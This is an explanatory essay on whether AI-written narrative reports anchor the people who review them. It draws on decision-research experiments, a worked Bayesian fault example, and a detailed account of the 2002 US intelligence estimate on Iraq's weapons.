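# Do AI-written explanations anchor the people who check them?

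## The question and how to measure an answer

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an explanation of an event as easily as they answer a question. Companies, hospitals and government offices have begun using them to draft incident reports, diagnoses, audits and intelligence summaries. Usually a person, the reviewer, has to check the draft and accept or reject its conclusion before anyone acts on it. The draft is normally a narrative, a written account that ties the evidence together into one cause or conclusion. A bare recommendation is a simpler kind of machine advice that gives the answer without reasons.

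Suppose a company's payment service fails overnight. By morning, an AI system has read the logs and written a clear two-page report, which says that a faulty update released that evening slowed the servers and caused them to drop customers' payments. The engineer who must sign off the report finds nothing wrong with it. Has the report made her a worse investigator than she would have been without it? She might find evidence against the AI's conclusion but revise her view too little, skip a test she would otherwise have run, or never consider another cause, such as a failing disk.

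### Three errors and how to detect them

Anchoring occurs when a person's final judgment stays too close to the first answer they saw. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

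An AI system's answer usually carries information, so a sensible reader should move some way towards it, whereas any movement towards a random number is a mistake. Researchers therefore ask for an independent judgment first and then compute the "weight of advice", which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between the first judgment and the advice. A pathologist who estimates 30% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts judge image patches first without AI predictions and then, after a two-week break, with them. The predictions influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own first judgments did. The researchers call this a moderate anchoring effect, but they note that giving independent advice half the weight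 is generally rational, so showing that anyone moved too far also requires knowing the right answer.

Premature closure means ending an inquiry before the checks that could have changed its conclusion. Medical writers often define it more loosely, as accepting a diagnosis "without sufficient information" (*Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency medicine). An observer can count checks more easily than measure whether information was sufficient. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) counted checks in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, using a mannequin that simulated a heart attack. In one version, the "patient" mentioned that his family doctor suspected a blood clot in the lung. That remark cut the rate of correct diagnoses from 92% to 27% among medical students and from 95% to 65% among physicians.

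Although the students who heard the wrong diagnosis had an extra minute, they asked a median of seven questions, the same as a control group that heard no diagnosis. Counting questions would have missed the harm, which appeared in whether students ordered the crucial test, an electrocardiogram. In the control group, 51 of 52 students either ordered it or named the heart attack, compared with 28 of 52 in the misled group. Of the 23 misled physicians, 21 did at least one of these. Several physicians had the wrong diagnosis in mind but still ordered the test that could correct it, so a wrong first answer can distort people's judgment without stopping them from investigating further. The sample of physicians was small, and the misleading information was only a diagnosis from a human doctor, with no explanation.

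Reading time is another measure. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 students written cases, some of which opened with a striking but misleading finding. In those cases, reading time fell from 0.490 to 0.436 seconds per word, and the average accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.11. The researchers concede that faster reading is not proof of premature closure, since the students may have kept reading only to confirm their first idea. They had also told the students to work as quickly as possible. A third possible measure is how often people leave a question open when they are allowed to. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants suspended judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it.

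Neglect of alternatives means failing to think of other explanations or giving them too little probability. An experimenter can measure it by asking people to list every cause they consider possible and give each a probability, then comparing the answers of those who read the narrative with the answers of those who did not. Tversky and Kahneman gave a reason to expect a difference. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can imagine it, so they may grossly underestimate a danger that does not come to mind. An AI narrative about a faulty update makes that cause very easy to imagine, but not the others. Psychologists have since tested Tversky and Kahneman's idea with stories.

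A reader might fall into these errors through automation bias, which means following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, or missing what the machine did not flag. The concept comes from studies of pilots in flight simulators. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates errors of commission (obeying a wrong instruction) from errors of omission (overlooking a problem because no alarm sounded). Rosbach and colleagues measured errors of commission by counting the correct first judgments that experts abandoned for wrong AI advice, and found a rate of about 7%.

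Fluency is how easily a text is read and understood, and readers can mistake it for a sign of truth. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, review experiments in which people were more likely to believe statements that they had encountered before, that rhymed, or that stood out clearly from the screen's background. They argue that relying on fluency is reasonable as long as most of the statements a person encounters are true. Language models make that condition harder to count on, because they write false accounts as smoothly as true ones. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 readers rated fluent fabrications 6.28 on average and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

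### Evidence that fits a story without favouring it

Before the engineer reads anything, she thinks a faulty update (cause A) is 50% likely, a failing disk (B) 30% and a surge in traffic (C) 20%. The narrative is based on a pattern in the logs, where requests slowed down and then timed out. That pattern has a probability of 0.9 if either the update or the disk was to blame, and 0.3 if traffic was.

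She uses Bayes' rule to revise her beliefs. She multiplies each cause's starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that cause, which gives 0.45, 0.27 and 0.06, and divides each product by their sum, 0.78. The probability that the update (A) is the cause rises to about 58%. Then she removes the update from one server, and the errors continue. This result has a probability of 0.1 under A, 0.8 under B and 0.5 under C. The same calculation now lowers the probability of A to about 15% and raises that of B to about 74%.

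| Cause | At the start | After the narrative's evidence | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty update | 50% | 58% | 15% |
| B: failing disk | 30% | 35% | 74% |
| C: traffic surge | 20% | 8% | 10% |

Every sentence about the logs may have been accurate, and the logs do fit a faulty update very well, but they fit a failing disk equally well. The odds between A and B were therefore five to three both before and after the engineer read the narrative. The update became more probable only because the traffic surge became less probable. The test result was eight times as likely under B as under A, which makes it diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than under another.

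We can use the same numbers to see how each error would affect the engineer's estimate that the update is the cause. If she stops investigating after reading, her estimate stays at 58% and she never runs the test. If she runs it but lowers her estimate only to 40%, she has anchored. If she never thinks of the disk and divides its probability proportionally between the other two causes, her estimate is 88% after the logs and still 60% after the test.

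People are poor at noticing when evidence doesn't favor one conclusion over another. Tversky and Kahneman told subjects that a group consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or the reverse, and described one member, "Dick", in terms that suited both professions equally and so should not have changed their estimates. Subjects put the chance that Dick was an engineer at 50% in both versions, although they had used the proportions correctly when given no description. Tversky and Kahneman also described an "illusion of validity", in which people grow confident in a conclusion because a description fits it well, as a well-made narrative is built to do, even when the description is scanty or unreliable.

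### Why agreement is a poor measure

Many experiments record whether people follow the machine's advice instead of asking them for probabilities. The share of cases in which people follow it is called reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies and point out that a person can over-rely by accepting wrong advice or under-rely by rejecting right advice, and that a count of agreements conceals both.

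In a hypothetical example, a machine answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. A cautious reviewer follows it in 90% of the cases it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. For a compliant reviewer, the figures are 95% and 75%.

| | Cautious reviewer | Compliant reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong answers overridden (of 20) | 10 | 5 |
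| Reliance (of 100) | 82 | 91 |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 20 points |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 81 |

Discrimination is how much more often the reviewer follows the machine when it is right than when it is wrong. It has halved, but accuracy has barely changed because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one. Each percentage point gained in following right answers therefore offsets four points lost in rejecting wrong ones. Someone who approved every answer without reading it would be 80% accurate. An override is a decision against the machine, and it is productive when the machine was wrong. The compliant reviewer makes half as many productive overrides. If approving a wrong answer does far more harm than objecting needlessly, as it may in a fault investigation, this reviewer's performance is seriously worse despite the nearly equal accuracy.

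*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which describes how signals are distinguished from noise, to separate a person's general tendency to accept advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the same theory to argue that an interface can change how much evidence a person requires without a detectable change in accuracy or agreement.

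In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed right advice 69.9% of the time without written explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points, mainly because people agreed more often with an AI system that was usually right.

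Measuring acceptance of right and wrong answers separately can also make a result look less bleak. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people saw answers to hard science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. The paper describes such explanations as "persuasive but not informative". But the gap between the two rates widened from 6 points to 16, so people became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they also accepted a few more wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the estimates of both changes are imprecise.

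A reviewer who agrees with the machine may have reached the same answer alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore count reliance only where the machine's answer differs from the person's own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the machine equally often but chooses the best cases in which to do so. The person's shortfall is the loss from poor discrimination, which means following the machine in the wrong cases. If the ideal decision-maker could do better still by also choosing how often to follow the machine, that further gain is the loss from relying too much or too little. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) offers a simpler measure. When the AI system contradicted their first choice, people switched in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was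 wrong.

### Two comparison groups

To measure the effect of a narrative, a study needs to compare people who read the narrative with two other groups, one that works unaided and one that sees only the AI's recommendation. Comparing narrative readers only with unaided people mixes the effect of the reasons with the effect of learning the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), unaided people got 24.6% of visual puzzles right, and groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The groups with AI help did not differ reliably from one another, whether they saw a written explanation or only the answer. Without a group that saw only the answer, the explanation would have looked very effective.

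In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave the same 27 people help in stages. Accuracy was 37.0% before any help, 49.8% after the AI system's answer and 48.8% after its explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 at the same stages, so the explanation made people more confident without making them more accurate.

A study also needs an unaided group to show whether wrong advice makes people do worse than they would alone. Mishra and colleagues had none. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, included all three groups. When the AI system was wrong, people who saw its suggestion in any form made more wrong decisions than people who saw none, and written reasoning pushed them further towards the error.

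Explanations sometimes pass this test. Cohen and colleagues also used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI system that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, and those who also read its explanation scored 72.5%. Those who read the explanation followed right answers more often and also corrected more of the wrong ones, 47.5% against 27.5%, though they still missed more than half. A written argument may be easier to check when the problem is also in words.

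## The 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons

Experiments are the best way to measure how a narrative affects its reviewers, but official inquiries have reconstructed a few real failures in enough detail to show what happened to each doubt. In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies completed a 90-page account of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. People wrote it without AI. Analysts from several agencies checked the draft and some objected to important parts, but the final version kept its main conclusions, which were wrong.

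The document was a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint judgment by US intelligence agencies. The agencies stated with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and with "high confidence" that it had biological and chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, sent to look for the weapons after the invasion, found no significant stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

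Most of what follows comes from two American inquiries. One is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The other is *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

The agencies reasonably suspected that Iraq was again hiding weapons programmes. Iraq had used chemical weapons, and before the 1991 Gulf War it had hidden much of its nuclear programme, which American analysts badly underestimated. The WMD Commission did not blame the agencies for their suspicion, but it objected that the suspicion "hardened into a presumption", so that analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons.

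The agencies also worked fast. A senator requested the estimate on 9 September, and they printed it on 1 October, although such a document usually takes months. Analysts had one all-day meeting to argue over the draft. Outside experts would normally have read it too, but this time they did not. A senior official told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. The commission concluded that the rush did not substantially affect the judgments.

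### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made from a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA decided they were probably parts for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to separate out the kind of uranium used in bombs. Iraq said the tubes were casings for small artillery rockets.

The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, examined both explanations in an eight-page analysis in August 2001. The tubes were about half as wide as Iraq's earlier prototype centrifuge, and their walls were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium rotors. But they had the same dimensions and alloy as tubes that Iraq had told international inspectors it used for its 81-millimetre rockets. Iraq still had 66,737 of those rocket tubes in 1996. The department called centrifuge use "credible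 but unlikely".

Every agency agreed that Iraq could have built centrifuges from the tubes. But this was weak evidence for centrifuges over rockets, just as the logs in the payment example fitted a failing disk as well as a faulty update. The tubes exactly matched those in Iraq's existing rockets, which was much stronger evidence for rockets, since a centrifuge designer had no technical reason to choose those dimensions.

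Some analysts explained the match by calling the rockets a "cover story". Iraq might well have claimed that the tubes were for rockets if it had a secret centrifuge programme, but it would have said the same if it wanted rockets, so its statement was nearly worthless as evidence either way. Yet analysts counted it in favour of centrifuges. In the WMD Commission's view, almost nothing could disprove their theory.

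The CIA did seek other opinions. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made CIA analysts more confident. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, which the Energy Department had published a year earlier in a report they said they never received. In September 2002, the CIA also gave a team of contractors a stack of documents about the tubes. The contractors consulted no other agency and endorsed the centrifuge explanation the next day. Neither review really tested that explanation, because the reviewers lacked the evidence most likely to change their minds.

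The CIA made one decision that fits the definition of premature closure almost exactly. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian model, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications to see whether the tubes matched. The agency refused in early September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

The rocket explanation also had a weakness, because Iraq had demanded more precise manufacturing than a cheap rocket seemed to need. The Energy Department replied that inexperienced engineers often set needlessly strict specifications when they copy a design. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group heard that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications hoping to make the rockets more accurate, and that some had feared blame for rejected parts.

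The estimate did include objections from the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau, in long text boxes. But the main text attributed the centrifuge explanation to "most agencies", which gave the government's nuclear specialists no more weight than anyone else.

The agencies' agreement about the nuclear programme as a whole was even more misleading. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme if they had not had the tubes as evidence. The Energy Department rejected that evidence but reached the same conclusion from other signs, including a report, later found to rest on forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Each side thought the other's main evidence was inadequate, but a reader who counted conclusions would have found that only the State Department's bureau disagreed.

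Senior officials heard much more about the centrifuge explanation than about the objections to it. Between July 2001 and July 2002, the CIA produced at least nine further assessments that discussed the tubes. These added no new support for the explanation, and most went only to high-level policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not challenge them. George Tenet, the CIA's director, testified that he did not know about the dispute until mid-September 2002. Administration officials then played down the dissents as they argued for war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

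### Curveball

The claim about biological weapons came mainly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories, and that he had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers. The service would not let American officers question him, but it passed his statements to the DIA, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. DIA officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts could judge whether his story was technically plausible but had no way to tell whether he had seen what he described.

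The WMD Commission recorded how the wording changed as officials repeated the claim.

| Date | What the agencies or their leaders stated |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | Reporting from a single source "suggests" that Iraq has produced biological agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production units (Tenet, to senators) |
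| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons |

The evidence improved much less than the wording suggests. The estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources, but the three other informants had each supplied only one report on mobile facilities. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, which the estimate used. Another retracted his story after the war.

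Doubts about Curveball had begun early. In May 2000, an American official who met him noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign service handling him had said he spoke none. In 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the route his mobile factories supposedly took. Analysts set the images aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. In April 2002, a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his account, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, a representative of the service handling Curveball warned a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up.

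The two sides met at the CIA on 19 December 2002. A manager from the division that dealt with the foreign service argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The deputy director's assistant, who had called the meeting, regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case. In his draft summary the next day, the assistant began with the reasons for believing Curveball and described him as having passed "an exhaustive review". He mentioned only in a later section of questions and answers that the foreign service might be losing faith in Curveball.

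The commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. The division chief said he warned Tenet and his deputy before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. Neither man remembered the warning, and the commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell. Travel records later showed that Curveball was not in Iraq when the accident supposedly happened. The CIA questioned him directly for the first time in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later.

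### How uncertainty drops out

Both American inquiries used the term "layering" for a pattern that runs through the estimate. Analysts make an uncertain judgment, and someone then uses it as a premise for another without carrying the uncertainty forward. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted that analysts often have to build on earlier conclusions, but objected that the final reader could not see how many doubtful steps a conclusion rested on.

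Its main example concerns chemical weapons. Analysts saw a certain type of tanker truck in satellite images of Iraqi ammunition depots and took it as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons. They inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical munitions in the spring of 2002, and from those movements that it had resumed production and had stockpiled up to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it added within the past year. A later review found that the activity was probably ordinary maintenance and supply.

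Such a chain weakens quickly with each step. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is an 80% chance that the trucks indicate chemical weapons, an 80% chance that, if they do, Iraq is moving munitions, and an 80% chance that, if it is moving them, it has resumed production. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A writer who treats each "probably" as settled before taking the next step will still call the conclusion probable, or even certain.

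Analysts also misjudged the satellite pictures because they did not know how much coverage had increased. Coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, so some of the increase in activity that analysts saw may only have been an increase in the number of photographs.

Uncertainty was also lost when analysts used a judgement about one kind of weapon to support a judgement about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds, because they thought a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. The estimate's high confidence about chemical weapons therefore depended partly on Curveball, although he had told the agencies nothing about them.

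Much the same thing happened in Britain when the government presented its intelligence to the public. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in July 2004 by a committee under Lord Butler, found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had omitted the intelligence committee's warnings about how limited its information was (RFE/RL, 2004). Readers may therefore have thought that there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was. British analysts had been more careful about the tubes than most of the Americans. They agreed that Iraq could adapt them for centrifuges but noted that they had no definitive evidence that it meant to.

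### Jervis's reply

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who had examined an earlier intelligence failure for the CIA, thought the inquiries had drawn the wrong lesson. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) and the book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he agreed that the analysts had not tested other hypotheses, had paid too little attention to missing evidence and had expressed too much certainty. But he denied that these faults were the main reason the estimate was wrong.

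He argued that the analysts had drawn the most plausible inference from what they knew. Iraq had built such weapons before, used some of them and lied about them. It had then endured years of costly sanctions that it could apparently have ended by proving it had disarmed. In fact, Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stockpiles but continued to obstruct inspectors, partly because he wanted to look strong to his enemies. That explanation would have seemed like fantasy in 2002.

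Jervis concluded that better methods would mainly have made the agencies less confident. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose an analyst thinks, from Iraq's history alone, that there is an 80% chance it has hidden weapons. Learning that Curveball lied removes a reason to go above 80%, but it is not evidence that Iraq has disarmed. If inspectors would find nothing 60% of the time when Iraq had hidden weapons, and every time when it had none, then a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 0.48 ÷ 0.68, or about 71%. This careful analyst would still wrongly report that Iraq probably has weapons.

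Jervis also partly defended the habit of trusting reports that fit what one already believes. Everyone judges new information against what they know, and scientists rightly distrust a result that contradicts a well-supported theory. The mistake is to accept a report because it fits a belief and then cite the report as independent support for that belief.

His last objection was about hindsight. Investigators who know that Curveball lied will notice every early warning about him and overlook the reports that seemed to support him. The investigators had also studied a failure without checking whether the agencies used the same methods when they were right. If analysts also routinely discount denials and rely on history when they are right, those habits alone cannot explain the failures.

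Jervis's argument is convincing about the broad conclusion that Iraq had weapons. The WMD Commission doubted that closer attention to Iraqi politics would have changed that conclusion. His argument is weaker for the tubes, because the commission found that the critical facts were "known or knowable" and the Energy Department reached the right answer in 2001, without hindsight. Yet, as Jervis would have predicted, getting the most important piece of evidence right did not lead the department to the right conclusion. It still believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

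### What a single failure can show

The estimate shows that experts can refuse an easy and relevant check because they already believe a story, even when a great deal depends on the answer. It also shows people neglecting alternatives on a large scale. The agencies had formal ways to challenge a shared assumption, such as "red teams" whose job is to argue the other side, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign that anyone had used them to ask whether Iraq had any active weapons programmes.

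Anchoring is harder to establish. The CIA held to its first view of the tubes through 18 months of objections, but most of its analysts had suspected Iraq long before they read any paper about tubes, and that suspicion may explain their persistence better than an earlier written account does. Without comparison groups, no one can separate the effect of the estimate's reasoning from the effect of its conclusions. The WMD Commission suspected that the estimate's length made the evidence look plentiful and encouraged people to read only the summary.

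All three errors have other possible explanations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden change in the agencies' views in 2002 suggested, but did not prove, undue political influence. Both American inquiries looked for such influence and found no evidence that it had altered the judgments, although the commission heard that some managers rewarded analysts who agreed with the consensus. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, attributed much of the error about the tubes to technical incompetence, including simple numerical mistakes, which can lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion without any bias towards it.

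Israeli military intelligence had earlier made a similar mistake with the opposite result. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel when they attacked on 6 October 1973. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, found that Israeli military intelligence had clung to an assumption, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Officers therefore explained the build-up of Egyptian troops as an exercise. In both countries, analysts used a once-reasonable belief to explain away the evidence against it, but the Israelis missed a real threat and the Americans saw one that did not exist. Teaching analysts to be either more or less suspicious would have prevented only one of these mistakes.

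Investigators studied both cases because they had ended badly, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often a strong shared story misleads analysts. Before 1991, the same willingness to disbelieve Iraq's denials would have helped American analysts.

### A rule about alternatives

Before the WMD Commission finished its work, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required intelligence agencies to set up ways of producing alternative analysis. The commission welcomed this but called such mechanisms "at best, an incomplete solution", because a separate team that challenges a finished judgment arrives too late. It wanted analysts to weigh each piece of evidence against several hypotheses as they worked.

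Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, turned these ideas into standards for written analysis. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate what they have learned from what they assume. If the 2002 estimate had met these standards, readers would have known how much it depended on Curveball and on a few trucks. The 2015 version also requires "analysis of alternatives", which means identifying and assessing other plausible hypotheses, especially when the uncertainty is large. It doesn't prescribe a method for this. One option is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which researchers have since tested.

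The directive governs what analysts write, but it cannot ensure that anyone weighs the alternatives properly. The 2002 estimate had already set out the rocket explanation at length, in the words of the government's nuclear experts.

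## Experiments on stories and missing causes

Psychologists have tested how people judge a murder trial when the same evidence is presented in a different order, which nobody can do with the 2002 estimate. This is one of several older experiments, none involving AI, in which researchers changed the order, completeness or appearance of information and measured how people's judgments changed. In most of them, nobody told the participants what to conclude, so those results cannot come from deference to someone else's answer.

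### Jurors and the order of evidence

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that jurors decide a case by turning the evidence into a story. Witnesses at a trial describe events out of sequence, nobody saw some of the crucial moments, and the meaning of one statement often depends on several others. According to the "story model", jurors arrange the evidence into a chain of causes, intentions and actions, and fill the gaps from what they know of similar events. They learn the possible verdicts from the judge and choose the one that best fits their story. For example, a juror who believes that the defendant was "pinned against a wall" has to decide whether this counts as being unable to escape, which the law may require for self-defence.

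A juror who can think of several stories accepts the most coherent one. In the model, a coherent story is complete, contains no contradictions and resembles the way things usually happen. Her confidence depends on this coherence, on how well the story fits the verdict, and on whether it is the only good one available. If two stories are coherent, she should be very uncertain.

Pennington and Hastie already had some support for the model. In interviews, mock jurors who chose different verdicts told different stories about the evidence, although they understood the verdicts in much the same way. In a memory test, jurors tended to "recognise" sentences that belonged to the story behind their verdict, including some they had never heard. But the jurors might have chosen a verdict first and made up a story to justify it. To find out whether stories influence verdicts, the researchers had to make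 a story easier or harder to build without changing the evidence.

In one experiment, 130 college students listened to a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the events as they happened, or in witness order, as in the original testimony. The students then chose between murder and not guilty. The table gives the percentage who chose murder.

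| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The conviction rate was 78% when only the prosecution used story order and 31% when only the defense did. The evidence was the same hundred sentences each time, so it cannot justify both rates. When both sides used the same order, the rate was about 60%, whichever order it was. Story order helped each side regardless of the other side's order, so the two effects roughly cancelled out when both sides used it. The students also rated evidence in story order as stronger, and their rating of one side's case depended partly on how the other side had presented its own. In later experiments by the same two researchers, jurors remembered the evidence equally well in either order, so better memory does not explain the effect.

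Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other students, although the model implies that having two good stories to choose between should have made them less sure. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, but they took it as further evidence that the strength of the competing story matters. Perhaps these students felt that they understood the case. If so, a reviewer's confidence in a clear report may also come from understanding it, whether or not she has ruled out other explanations.

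The experiment fits neglect of alternatives better than the other two errors. Students seem to have given too little weight to whichever account they had to piece together themselves. The experiment cannot show which group judged best, because nobody knows what conviction rate the evidence justified.

*The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) reports another result that looks more like anchoring. When an opening statement previewed the prosecution's story, 75% of mock jurors voted to convict, compared with 40% when it previewed the defence's story. An engineer who reads the summary of an AI report before she looks at the logs is in a similar position. There was no group that heard neither preview, so the figures do not show how far each preview moved the jurors.

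Hastie also compared a weak defence story with no defence story. Conviction rates were 48–54% with the weak story and 42–45% without one. The difference could be due to chance, but the weak story did not help the defendant much. Adding a weak paragraph about another possible cause to a report may therefore achieve little.

### The car that will not start

Jurors know that a trial has two sides, but someone reading a fault report may not know which causes it omits. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment on this problem that they published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that won't start.

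One group of 93 students saw the full tree, which had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh category covered all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category. Another 29 students did the same with a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Both groups read a warning that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility.

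Students with the short tree should have put all the missing causes under "other problems". The last column of the table shows what they would have answered if they had completely forgotten those causes and divided the missing share proportionally among the categories they could see.

| Cause | Full tree | Short tree | Short tree if students forgot the missing causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 43% |
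| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 32% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Everything else | 47% | 14% | 13% |

On average, the students answered almost exactly as if they had completely forgotten the missing causes, like the engineer who never thinks of the failing disk. A different short tree, without the battery, fuel and engine branches, gave a similar result. The 26 students who saw it assigned 23% of failures to other problems, while the estimates from the full tree implied 61%.

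Relabelling could explain part of this. A student who saw no branch for the ignition might have counted a faulty spark plug as an engine problem rather than forgetting it. But relabelling would not change the total number of failures, so it cannot easily explain a second study, in which people who saw a short tree also judged that cars failed to start less often.

The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. The 13 mechanics with the full tree assigned 6% of failures to other problems. The 16 with the short tree assigned 21.5%, but judging by the full-tree group's estimates, the right figure was 44%. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students to the omissions.

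That is a little harsh. If the mechanics had completely forgotten the missing causes, they would have assigned only about 10% to other problems. They closed about a third of the gap between that figure and the correct one, while the students with the same tree closed almost none of it. The groups were too small for a precise comparison, but the mechanics' knowledge seems to have helped. They still fell well short, even with an explicit warning and a category for whatever was missing.

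Of these experiments, the fault tree study measures neglect of alternatives most directly. It also shows that people can make this error without a persuasive story, since a fault tree is only a list of causes, with no argument for any of them.

### Explaining one possibility

People can also become too confident in a possibility merely by explaining how it could be true. In a typical experiment described by Hirt and Markman, some participants imagine or explain a hypothetical future outcome. Those who explain it then consider it more likely than participants who do neither. The experimenters choose the outcome, so their choice is no more evidence about the future than the wheel of fortune was about African countries. The effect therefore closely resembles anchoring, although participants start from a possibility rather than an answer that someone has endorsed.

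Koehler reviewed these experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed an explanation for the effect. To explain how something could be true, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes how they see the problem, how they judge the evidence and what information they look for. All three changes favour the assumed possibility over its rivals.

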